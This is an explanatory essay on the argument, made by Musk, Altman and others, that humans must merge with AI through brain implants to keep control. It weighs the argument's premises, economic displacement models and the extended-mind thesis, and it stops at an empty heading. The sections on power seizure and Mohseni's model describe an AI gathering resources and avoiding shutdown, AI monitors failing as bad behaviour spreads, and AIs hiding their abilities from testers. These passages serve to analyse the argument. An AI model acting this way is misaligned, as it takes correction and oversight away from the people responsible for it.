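# The argument that humans must merge with AI to stay in control

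## What the argument says and who makes it

Several prominent technologists expect AI to far surpass human intelligence, and they expect people who stay as they are to lose their influence over events when it does. They argue that people can keep that influence only by merging with AI, which means connecting themselves to it so closely that person and machine act as one agent.

The best-known advocates are Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They have in mind a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain. The argument requires only that the AI be so far ahead that an unaided person can neither follow its reasoning nor overrule it.

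Most versions of the argument also involve a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain, writing signals into it, or both. Neuralink, a company Musk founded in 2016, makes one. In January 2024 a surgeon opened the skull of Noland Arbaugh, whom an accident had left paralysed from the neck down, and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, a region that controls movement. The electrodes pick up the activity of nearby neurons and the implant sends it wirelessly to a computer, so Arbaugh can move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. Vance reports in *The Merge*, a profile of Arbaugh for Life magazine, that Silicon Valley calls the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one "the Merge". Arbaugh's implant restores some of what he lost in the accident, whereas the argument is about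 augmentation, which means raising a healthy person's abilities above the normal human range.

### Three things people mean by merging

The word "merge" covers at least three different arrangements that are easy to confuse. The loosest is heavy everyday reliance on software. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, which shares its title with Vance's profile, Altman wrote that people might plug electrodes into their brains or just become "really close friends with a chatbot", and he counted both as merging.

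A closer form of merger uses an implant that carries so much information between brain and machine that the user stops experiencing the AI as separate. Musk nearly always means this form when he talks about merging with AI.

Merging can also mean uploading, the transfer of a person's mind into a computer. Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that this was the "full-on-crazy version of the merge" and said he would love it, according to *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a hostile Truthdig essay by Emile Torres. Torres writes that two years later Altman signed up with the startup Nectome to have his brain digitised when he dies.

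These three kinds of merger differ in what they would take to build and in how much of the original person would remain. Evidence about phones or chatbots is relevant to the loosest kind but may be of very little use in assessing the other two.

### The idea before Neuralink

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who soon afterwards ran the Pentagon's office for computing research, published "Man-Computer Symbiosis" in 1960. His model was the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. Licklider had timed his own working day and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, on tasks such as finding data and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to take over that part while people set the goals and judged the results. People would work with the computers through displays and keyboards, without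 surgery. He also conceded that machines might one day do the thinking alone, and he presented the partnership as an interim stage that could last ten years or five hundred, not as a way to stop machines from taking over.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the two ideas closer together in his 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity". He used "singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive events, and he expected the means of reaching it to exist within thirty years. One route was AI. Another was "intelligence amplification", in which users become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent. He thought amplification might well be easier, since it starts from a mind that already works, but not obviously safer, because amplified humans would keep their evolved rivalries.

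Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, turned merging into a forecast with dates. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicts that microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels will connect neurons to computers, and puts the singularity in 2045. The 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI*, keeps that date and predicts that people will begin connecting their brains to the cloud in the 2030s. Kurzweil sees merging as the next stage of evolution and, on the whole, very good news, and fear of losing control to a separate AI is not his main reason for supporting it.

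### Musk and Altman turn it into a defence

That motive became prominent in June 2016, when Musk spoke at the Code Conference in California. He said that AI might reduce people to something like house cats, and proposed a "neural lace", which South China Morning Post (2016) described as a wireless brain-computer system that might be inserted through the jugular vein without opening the skull. According to Digital Trends, he said the remedy that seemed "maybe the best one" was a digital layer above the cortex. He had not yet committed to building it, but Trusted Reviews reported him saying that he probably should if nobody else did. He founded Neuralink the same year.

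In Dubai in February 2017, Musk said that a fast interface with the brain "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem", as quoted in Linux Pro Magazine. The control problem is how to keep an AI far more capable than its makers acting as they want. The usefulness problem seems to have meant, for Musk, what would be left for people to do. Solving the first would not necessarily solve the second, because a person might be safe from AI and still have nothing to offer beside it.

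Musk's fullest statement of the argument appeared two months later in *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a very long explainer on Wait But Why by the blogger Tim Urban, who had interviewed him at length. Musk reasons roughly as follows. AI will far surpass human intelligence, and then either a small group will monopolise it or the AI itself will go rogue. Trying to prevent its construction is hopeless. In 2015 Musk had told Urban that nobody should build superintelligent AI, but by 2017 he had decided that his warnings were having no effect and that he had better help to develop it well. The remaining option is to close the gap between people and AI, which for Musk depends on bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between them. A slow link would leave the AI to act independently, but a fast enough one would make it part of the person, related to the cortex as the cortex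 is to the limbic system, the seat of emotion and drive. Anyone who wanted such an extension could have one, and billions of these human-AI pairs would decide the future together.

He also did not want digital superintelligence to get too far ahead of the merged interface. He had rejected genetic enhancement as too slow, since a human being takes twenty years to grow up. He guessed that people without disabilities would be able to use an implant in eight to ten years, which meant 2025 to 2027.

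Altman's 2017 essay reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning bandwidth. He argued that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict, so it is better to have a single team whose members care about each other. He thought the merge was probably unstoppable and had begun some years earlier, with phones, social media feeds and search engines that already shaped what people did, felt and thought. He left open whether humans would work out what a successful merge looks like or would serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade out. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In the 2016 interview, he had put the point more starkly, saying that any future without a merge would have humans enslaving the AI or the AI enslaving them.

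### Merge Labs and the argument in 2026

Farahany (2025), in *The Tech Titans Are Coming for Your Brain*, described reports that Altman was co-founding Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company. It was exploring gene therapy to alter brain cells so that an implanted ultrasound device could both detect and modulate their activity. Farahany wrote that the company had already reached a valuation of $850 million. However, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that this figure was a target, and that Altman was on the founding team but would not be investing.

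Altman's other company, OpenAI, did invest. Its *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced on 15 January that OpenAI was joining the seed round, a startup's first large fundraising. SiliconANGLE reports that Bloomberg put the round at $252 million, while a source told TechCrunch it was $250 million. The other backers reportedly included Bain Capital and the video-game billionaire Gabe Newell. The co-founders are the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman and the entrepreneurs Alex Blania, Sandro Herbig and Altman, who is involved "in a personal capacity". The project began inside Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit that had built a system for imaging the brain with ultrasound. Merge Labs says it will use molecules instead of the electrodes others use, and will avoid putting implants into brain tissue.

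The company's stated mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence and so maximise "human ability, agency, and experience". Its name comes from the argument, but OpenAI presents the investment as a step towards a more natural way for people to use AI. OpenAI's announcement does not mention superintelligence or people losing control. OpenAI also promises to collaborate on AI models for the research.

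D. Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur who spent years building AI, became a new advocate of the survival case that spring. He told the TED 2026 conference in Vancouver that his listeners would one day choose to have a chip in their brains. A colleague would get one first, they would hold out for a while as they had with smartphones, and then they would give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with", as Center for Genetics and Society (2026) quotes him in an excerpt from a news article on the talk. In its blurb for Phoenix in *Why humans should merge with AI*, TED says that people need to "eat the AI". According to Recall's *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), a machine-made summary and so only a rough guide to what he said, his main analogy was the merger some two billion years ago in which separate cells combined and gave complex cells their mitochondria. On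 this account, an AI that stays separate will replace people, and the alternative is to make it part of them.

Musk has continued to make parts of this case. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reported in January that he planned to increase production of Neuralink's chips during the year, as part of an effort to help humans keep pace with superintelligent AI. It also reported that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligent AI, wants to delay having children until Neuralink or a similar technology can augment their intelligence. In June, *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (The News International, 2026) covered remarks circulating on social media in which Musk reportedly promised "superhuman cybernetic abilities".

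Vesti.bg's *Мъск*, a Bulgarian article based on reporting by The Information, reports that Musk took a different line in August. He told more than 1,000 employees of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had just bought, that AI models would inevitably become too capable for humans to control, and concluded that his own AI division should build such systems before its rivals did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could not make sense of his reason for wanting to build them first. The Bulgarian account of the speech does not mention merging, so Musk seems to have at least two answers to the same fear.

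Altman's recent comments are vaguer. He told the New Yorker in 2026 that his "definition of winning" is that people "crazy uplevel". Torres takes this to mean that Altman wants everyone to become a disembodied digital mind. That is possible given what Altman said in 2016, but he could just as well have meant that people would have a very good chatbot.

The nearest thing to a working example is a modest prototype. A Russian news item, *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), reports that Neuralink's engineers tested it over 72 hours in the home of a trial participant with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He can no longer move or speak unaided. He silently says "Hey, Neuralink" and forms a request, and Grok, the AI agent from Musk's company, takes over the computer and carries it out. His brain implant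 is connected to a capable AI, but he is giving an order to an assistant, which is well short of experiencing the AI as himself.

### The argument step by step

No advocate sets the reasoning out as a list of premises. Put together from what they have said, it looks like this:

1. AI that far surpasses human abilities will come.
2. People without augmentation will then lose their economic role and their influence (the obsolescence premise).
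3. A slow link keeps AI separate from a person, and a fast enough link would make it part of that person (the bandwidth premise).
4. A person coupled to AI performs better than the same AI without the person (the contribution premise).
5. In the merged system the human's goals direct the AI, and not the reverse (the steering premise).
6. If billions of people each merge with an AI, no person, firm or machine can dominate (the dispersal premise).
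7. Nothing better will be available in time, and merging will be.

Therefore people must merge with AI to stay in control.

The conclusion contains two claims. One is that people who do not merge will lose control, which rests on premises 1, 2 and 7. If premise 1 is false, there is no threat, and if premise 2 is false, people can keep their say without merging. Premise 7 rules out the alternatives, such as stopping the development of superintelligence or building a separate AI that reliably defers to people. How much premise 7 has to rule out depends on what "control" means. A kindly AI that made its own decisions would keep people alive and comfortable, so it would count as a better alternative for someone who cares only about survival, but not for someone who wants people to have a say. Musk and Altman move between these two aims without clearly saying so.

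The other claim, that people who merge will keep control, depends on premises 3, 4 and 5. If premise 3 fails, the person owns a very powerful tool but is still, in Musk's terms, separate from it. If premise 5 fails, the merged being may be as powerful as hoped, but its human half does not control it.

Advocates rarely state premise 4 explicitly, although Musk's phrase about the usefulness problem seems to presuppose it. The argument needs this premise as long as some AI remains unmerged and free to compete. A person who adds nothing to an AI's performance could perhaps still give it orders, but the pair would do no better than an AI working alone, and would do worse if the human slowed it down. Under premise 2, whoever performs worse loses influence.

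Premise 6 determines which people stay in control. If only the directors of one company merged and the other premises all held, some humans would still be in charge, so the bare conclusion that some humans will remain in control would be true without premise 6. Musk needs the premise because a small group with a monopoly on AI is one of the two disasters he set out to prevent.

Altman's version replaces premise 3 with the claim that a merge works because it turns humans and AI from rivals into a team with common interests, however they communicate. He therefore doesn't have to defend any claim about bandwidth. But his version relies more on premise 5, because humans could be the junior member of that team.

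People who make the argument often add that phone users have already begun to merge, and that competition will push everyone into it, which was Phoenix's point about the colleague with the chip. These claims are reasons to expect that people will merge, but not that they will be in control afterwards, so the conclusion does not depend on them.

### Strong and weak versions

In the strong version of the argument, merging is both necessary and sufficient for people to stay in control. This version requires premises 1 to 5 and 7, and also premise 6 if "people" means more than a few of them.

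On the weak version, merging improves the odds that humans stay in control. This version requires much less than the strong one. Premises 1 and 2 need only be likely enough to plan for, and premises 3, 4 and 5 need only hold to some useful degree. Other safeguards, even better ones, may be available, as long as merging adds something to them. However, the weak version has a condition that the strong version need not include, that the dangers of merging do not outweigh its benefits.

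Musk comes close to the strong version of the claim that merging is necessary. In the 2017 interview he gave people two options, to merge or to be left behind and useless, and Urban paraphrased him as saying that the only good option is to *be* AI. Musk is much more careful about whether merging would be enough. He said "maybe" in Dubai, and he conceded to Urban that a faster link would not solve every problem, calling it only "directionally correct".

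Altman wavers on whether merging is necessary. In his 2016 remark about enslavement, he treated it as necessary for avoiding conflict, but a year later he called it "probably our best-case scenario", which is a weak claim about the odds. He also talks of working out what a successful merge looks like, which implies that a merge can fail, so he does not treat merging as sufficient. Neither does Phoenix, if the summary of his talk is right. He presents the choice as merger or replacement, then warns that a merger fails when its parts do not hold together.

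None of the three clearly holds the full strong version, that merging is both necessary and sufficient. At their boldest, they assert that people have to merge, but they leave room for doubt about whether it will work. The weak version has clearer adherents further from the industry. Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds "some comfort" in the idea, "albeit a small amount", because he thinks an AI that is part of us would have its motives tied to ours more firmly than programming could tie them. This is premise 5, and he says openly that it rests on intuition.

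## Why people without augmentation are expected to lose control

Musk gave the best-known version of the obsolescence premise at the Code Conference in June 2016. He said that AI would leave people far behind at any rate of progress. In what he called "the benign situation", the gap in intelligence would be so wide that people would be "like a pet, or a house cat", as Trusted Reviews quotes him. The wording differs slightly in The Journal's *Tech billionaire believes robots will reduce us to the role of a 'house cat'*, and no official transcript exists, according to Musk Wiki's *Code Conference (2016)*, a fan page. Both news reports include the word "benign", though, so Musk was describing what happens if AI goes well. He added that with a high-bandwidth link to your "digital self", "then you're no longer a house cat".

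In Altman's version, humans and AI are two species competing for dominance. He also suggests in his 2017 essay that an AI might find the "differences between us and bonobos" barely worth discussing. Unlike Musk's version, Altman's assumes that AI will want to dominate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), object to the general habit of treating AI as "akin to a separate species". But Altman's point can hold in a weaker form, without the assumption that AI will want to dominate. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), a game-theoretic paper, assumes nothing about what goes on inside an AI. Its model requires only that AI systems behave as though they had aims, which may not be the aims their developers intended.

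The literature describes three ways people could lose control to AI, not all of which involve conflict. An AI might seize power, people might lose their economic value, or institutions might gradually stop serving people because they no longer need them.

### An AI seizes power

Suppose a company builds an AI that can make and carry out long plans and that understands its own situation, including that its makers can switch it off. Suppose too that training has left it with a goal slightly different from the one they intended. More money, computing power and influence would help it pursue almost any goal, and a shutdown would hinder it, so the AI has a reason to gather power and avoid correction. If it is also far better than people at strategy and persuasion, it will probably succeed.

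Philosophers call the middle step instrumental convergence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several arguments of this kind, including one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who focuses on systems that combine advanced capabilities, planning and strategic awareness.

The argument depends heavily on the AI's goal being open-ended. An AI that wanted a fixed quantity of something could get it and stop. Matthew Barnett, whose 2024 essay Mohseni discusses, argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni concedes this for an AI that can get what it wants without taking anything people use. But an AI with an open-ended goal can always use more land, energy and materials, and it can make people worse off by outbidding them for these, without attacking anyone.

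### People lose their economic value

Suppose an AI can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work for 10 cents of computing. No employer will then pay the bookkeeper more than 10 cents for that hour, however good she is, because the AI is always available at that price. If she used to earn $30 an hour, she would now have to work 300 hours to earn what she used to earn in one.

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) builds a model of the whole economy on this idea. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived, meaning that people know how to do all economically valuable work with computers, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. If replicating an hour of someone's work takes α units of computing, and each unit produces A dollars' worth of output, the person can't earn more than A × α dollars for that hour. In the bookkeeper's case, that limit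 is 10 cents.

The usual objection comes from David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Ricardo showed that a country that is worse at making everything can still profit from trade, because the better country has limited time and gains most by spending it where its advantage is largest. The economics writer Noah Smith applied this to AI in 2024. If only a million machines could run the AI, and each could earn $200 an hour designing drugs, then using one for an hour of bookkeeping would cost $200 in lost drug design, even if the electricity cost only 10 cents. A human bookkeeper could keep charging $30 an hour and still be much cheaper.

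If firms can build more machines at a full cost of 10 cents per hour of use, they will keep building for as long as a new machine earns more than that. Eventually drug design has all the machines it can profitably use, the next machine earns about 10 cents an hour, and the bookkeeper's pay falls to that level too. So the market price of computing still limits wages, even with comparative advantage. Smith's argument shows only that this price can be high while AI capacity is scarce. Once firms can copy AI cheaply, people will still trade with AI, but they may earn too little to live on.

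Restrepo gives another reason why he thinks specialisation can't protect people indefinitely. Suppose AI took over half of the economy's essential tasks and people kept the other half. The AI half would grow with every new data centre, but the human half would stay the same size and limit the growth of the whole economy, so it would be profitable to automate that half too. He expects this to happen to all "bottleneck" work, meaning work that growth depends on, such as producing energy or advancing science. Other work, perhaps hospitality or live performance, might stay with people, though the cost of automating it would still limit their wages. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption, that all types of task cost about the same to automate, and reaches a result more favourable to people. If automating physical work takes enough computing power, people could keep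 some essential jobs for a very long time, and permanently if computing power stops growing.

High wages today are weak evidence that people without augmentation will keep control. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a model in which automation first raises wages, because people are still scarce in the tasks that machines can't do, and then lowers them steeply once machines can do those tasks too.

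A wage of 10 cents an hour need not mean destitution. Restrepo shows that if computing and human skill are the only scarce things in the economy, workers as a group can buy at least as much with their pay after AGI as they could before. They could always set up a zone without AI and trade with one another as before, so a competitive market has to pay them at least what they would earn there. AI labour would also have made bread and clothes far cheaper, so 10 cents would buy much more than it does now.

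A zone without AI needs fields and power stations, and AI firms might want the same land and energy. Restrepo admits that his proof fails once other resources are scarce, although he expects AI to expand their supply. Smith makes an exception to his own argument for the case where firms can turn energy into computing, because they might then profit from starving people to run more AI.

The claim that people would lose influence is better supported than the claim that they would lose income. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs up to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, which gives 10<sup>28</sup> for ten billion people. He cites an estimate that the world's computers might in the long run reach 10<sup>54</sup>. On those figures, human work would become a tiny part of the economy, and labour's share of income would fall towards zero. He writes that the economy would collapse if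 half of all workers stopped today, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed". Going on strike would then give workers little bargaining power.

People without augmentation might still have influence as owners. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computing power, and he suggests treating it as a public resource and sharing out the returns. A population that owned the computing power could be very rich without working. But it would depend on courts and governments to keep honouring its claims, and the third route covers whether they would.

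### Institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately push them to, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but more because these systems can't run without human work and cooperation. The money someone spends on a coffee, for example, comes mainly from labour that somebody else needs. About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour for more than a century.

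A government has similar reasons to keep its citizens educated, reasonably content and able to work, since it depends on their taxes. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. The ruler of an oil state needs taxpayers less, because the state has oil revenue, and so can listen to them less. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce governments' dependence on their citizens much further, because it could supply the tax revenue, the administration and the security forces all at once.

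In their account, the loss of control begins when firms and governments hand work to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, and those that refuse fall behind. As firms and governments rely on people less, they have less reason to give people what they want. Deliberate pressure also weakens, since a consumer without wages can't boycott much and a state with automated police has less to fear from a protest. Losing influence over one system then weakens people's influence over others. If voters ask the state to redistribute AI profits, for example, they come to depend on the state for their income, so the state gains leverage over them just as it stops needing their taxes. Eventually people can't command resources or influence outcomes, and they may never regain that ability.

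Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system involved did exactly what its owner asked. In one respect, this makes it more troubling than a seizure of power, because making each AI obedient wouldn't prevent it.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises the scenario because its feedback loops all run one way. People in it slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer "not necessarily", because firms that profit from AI will spend money on shaping both policy and opinion. Jedlička's is still a good objection to any claim that the process is inevitable, but it is less reassuring about the outcome. Resistance has most force while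 economies and armies still need people, so it would have to come early, before the damage was obvious to most of them.

Gradual disempowerment complicates the merger argument, because an implant would protect people from it only if institutions needed people with implants. That depends on whether the human in a human-AI pair still adds anything to what the AI can do alone.

### How far AI has taken over skilled work

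All three routes assume AI that is much more capable than today's, although the gap is closing quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR warns that its present tasks can't measure reliably beyond that length. Somebody would also have to check the results, because the model fails about half the time.

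Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans supervise this work, and the figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. In an outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

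The effects on the labour market are narrower so far. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Such a gap is what one would expect if firms were giving beginners' work to AI, but it doesn't prove that AI caused it, and there is no general collapse of employment. The figures show AI moving into skilled work, fastest inside the companies that make it, but they don't show people losing control.

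### Whether control requires equal intelligence

In his remark, Musk goes directly from people being far less intelligent than AI to their being its pets. That inference needs some defence, because people routinely direct others who are more capable than they are. A patient decides whether to have an operation that only the surgeon understands, and shareholders dismiss chief executives whose jobs they couldn't do.

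*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It separates whoever sets the goals from the system that carries them out, and the system can have most of the ability. A patient, for example, only has to want to get better and have a surgeon who is trying to bring that about. The definition does require that the parts of the system share the goal closely enough, and that the person can notice when something is going wrong and intervene.

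Patients can hold surgeons to account even though they know less about surgery. Surgeons want fees and a licence, have no special advantage outside the operating theatre, and can have other surgeons testify against them. A superintelligent AI might need nothing from the people it works for, and might be more capable than them in every field, including the law. People would probably have to ask another AI to check its work.

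In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide a stock of resources between them. Suppose the AI could produce 95 per cent as much without people as with them. Their cooperation is then worth 5 per cent of its output, and an AI that cares nothing for people will give up at most 5 per cent of the resources to keep it. If people need 8 per cent to live as well as they did before AI, the value of their cooperation won't secure enough. Their only other leverage is the damage they could do if talks broke down. If they could destroy a further 4 per cent of the AI's output, their leverage would total 9 per cent and an adequate deal would become possible.

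The AI's capability doesn't affect the first part of this calculation. A more capable AI produces more with people and more without them, in the same proportion, so the 5 per cent doesn't change. Being less intelligent than the AI therefore doesn't by itself make people lose their position. They lose it when the AI no longer needs them and they can no longer hurt it. Mohseni expects greater capability to bring about both, which is plausible, but the paper assumes this without deriving it.

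An AI that cared about people would change the result, because it would give them resources without needing anything in return. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed something close to this, in which developers give a machine the goal of satisfying human preferences but leave it uncertain what those preferences are. Mohseni quotes the claim that such a machine "will defer to human control actions".

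A machine that aims to benefit people can serve that goal better by letting a person switch it off. Suppose the machine estimates that a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the machine waits and lets a person switch it off when the plan is bad, the bad case is worth 0 and the expected value rises to 6. The person doesn't have to be as clever as the machine and only needs a better understanding of what people want.

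However, the person's judgement has to be good. If she is no better than a coin toss, she blocks half the good plans and lets through half the bad ones. Deferring to her is then worth only 3 − 2 = 1, and the machine would do better to ignore her. A superintelligence might rate human judgement of its more complicated plans that low. It would also have less reason to ask as it learned more about what people want. And nobody yet knows how to give a large AI model such a goal reliably. Russell's proposal refutes Musk's inference by showing that a gap in intelligence doesn't rule out control, but it leaves open whether developers will build deferential machines.

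Even if people build well-behaved AIs, those AIs have to stay well behaved. In another part of Mohseni's model, well-behaved AIs leave 5 per cent of resources to people, while others keep everything and so spread faster. Suppose monitors catch a badly behaved AI 20 per cent of the time and take half its resources. The expected penalty is 10 per cent, more than the 5 per cent it gains by behaving badly, so the well-behaved AIs win out. But if the monitors are themselves AIs drawn from the same population, they catch fewer badly behaved AIs as bad behaviour spreads. In this example, once more than half of the AIs are badly behaved, the expected penalty is too small to offset the gain, and bad behaviour spreads to the rest. Testing may not help much, because an AI that expects people to halt it if it shows its full ability has a reason to hide that ability, even if it means well.

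Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, think this reasoning has the wrong starting point. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and want to focus on how much power people give a system rather than how intelligent it is. According to a course page from Aalborg University, they expect the effects to unfold over decades and existing institutions to be enough to keep people in charge. According to a summary headed *Here's why we need to start thinking of AI as "normal"*, they also expect monitoring AI to become a new category of human work.

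AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes nearly all of this, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without giving it the right goals. Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with older technologies. The 2026 figures partly support each side. Anthropic's number rose from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months, much faster than the pace of electrification, but the labour market as a whole has changed much more slowly.

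Narayanan and Kapoor also consider "superintelligence" an incoherent idea, so part of their disagreement with Musk is about whether the threat will exist at all. For readers who think it will, their most useful point is that people decide how much authority to give AI. This is a strong answer to the takeover scenario, at least while people can still withhold that authority. It is a weaker answer to gradual disempowerment, because in that scenario people hand over the authority themselves, one sensible decision at a time.

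### What is wrong with being a house cat

A well-kept cat is warm, fed and safe, so when Musk called its situation benign he was conceding that people might live quite well. His objection must be to the cat's lack of control. It can choose where to sleep, but not where it lives or whether it breeds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the human equivalent, a population that remains numerous and prosperous but permanently loses its influence over where civilisation goes. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary delegation, in which people can still change the rules and take the authority back.

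Most people have very little influence over civilisation now, and some would happily trade it for comfort and good medicine. But they would then be like pets, which live well only as long as their owners want them. Mohseni points out that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them, even though their owners hadn't turned against them. On this view, control is valuable mainly as insurance, because without it people's welfare would depend on somebody else's continuing goodwill.

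Worries about security and objections to being a pet call for different remedies. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, argues that an AI will replace people unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. A baby can't control its mother in any ordinary sense or punish her, yet it usually does very well. An AI that reliably cared for people this way would satisfy someone who wanted only security, but not Musk, who objects to being even a well-treated pet. Russell's deferential machine might satisfy him, if anyone can build it, because it would leave the decisions to people without implants.

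## The claim that phone users are already cyborgs

Brain surgery is a lot to ask of healthy people, even those who accept that they may lose their influence to AI. Musk and Altman make it seem a smaller step by arguing that most people have already merged with their machines. "We're already cyborgs," Musk said in 2016, according to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk thinks we should insert ‘neural laces’ into our brains* (2016).

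He explained this at more length to Urban the following year, in the interview on Wait But Why. In his view, phones, computers and their applications already form an early version of the "digital tertiary layer" he wants to add above the cortex. He said one person with a laptop can out-calculate an Empire State Building full of people with calculators, and that leaving a phone behind feels like missing a limb. Musk thinks a slow connection holds this cyborg back, especially for output. People can send information only as fast as they speak or type, and he thinks they got slower when they moved from ten fingers to two thumbs.

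Urban concludes that people are cyborgs because of what they can do, whether the machinery is inside or outside the skull. An implant would therefore upgrade something people already have. He also expects implants to arrive so gradually that nobody will be shocked, and he counts the cochlear implants and deep-brain electrodes that thousands of people already have as the first steps.

Altman reaches the same starting point through different examples, the phones, social media feeds and search engines that he thinks already direct people's lives.

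The claim lets advocates of merging present an implant as a change of degree. They would otherwise have to explain why it is wise to cross the line between person and machine. But if people have already merged with their phones, an implant is only a faster phone, and anyone who objects has to explain why the speed matters. A difference of degree can still be a good reason to refuse, as with the difference between drinking a glass of wine a day and a bottle of whisky a day. Phone owners can also leave their phone in a drawer, or switch to a competitor's, without an operation.

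Musk's examples show that phones are powerful and that people miss them, but that doesn't make phones part of their users. A crane lets its operator lift ten tonnes and a smoker is miserable without cigarettes, yet nobody thinks the crane or the cigarettes are part of the person. The cyborg claim needs a test for when a tool becomes part of its user.

### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers proposed such a test in *The Extended Mind* (1998), well before the smartphone. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which a player fits falling shapes into gaps. She can rotate a shape in her head, which takes about a second, or press a button that rotates it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. They then imagine a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. They argue that if the implant's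 work counts as part of her thinking, the button's work should count too, because it does the same job and differs only in being outside her skull. Urban's remark about the skull is much the same argument.

Clark and Chalmers's main example is a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, remembers the address and walks there too. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, since the notebook does for him what memory does for her, and they consider the notebook part of his mind.

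Clark and Chalmers list the features that persuade them. Otto always has the notebook with him, can easily get at the information in it, and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant. He automatically trusts what he reads there, as Inga trusts her memory. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing.

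Clark and Chalmers also answer an objection similar to Musk's complaint about slow connections. Inga's memory presumably has a much faster link to the rest of her mind than Otto's notebook does. But suppose a third person, Lucy, has a biological memory with an unusually slow link. She takes longer to recall the address, but she still believes it. If that's right, a slow connection doesn't stop a phone from being part of its owner's mind. This supports Musk's claim that people are already cyborgs, but it weakens his reason for wanting an implant, because people wouldn't need a faster link to merge.

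In his 2003 book *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, Clark argues that human brains are unusually good at making tools part of their thinking, and that people were cyborgs in this sense long before electronics. *Exploring Human-Tech Hybridity at the Intersection of Extended Cognition and Distributed Agency* quotes his view that humans use instruments, media and notations to complement their brains more than any other creature does.

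His 2025 paper *Extending Minds with Generative AI* applies this to chatbots. Clark thinks fears of mental decline often overlook how long people have been building hybrid thinking systems, and he points to players of the board game Go, whose moves became more original after superhuman programs appeared. But he also wants people to get much better at judging when to trust an AI. The advice is sensible but fits awkwardly with the example of Otto, who trusts his notebook without judging it. Clark could answer that people also learn when to trust their own memories.

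### A notebook, a search engine and an AI assistant

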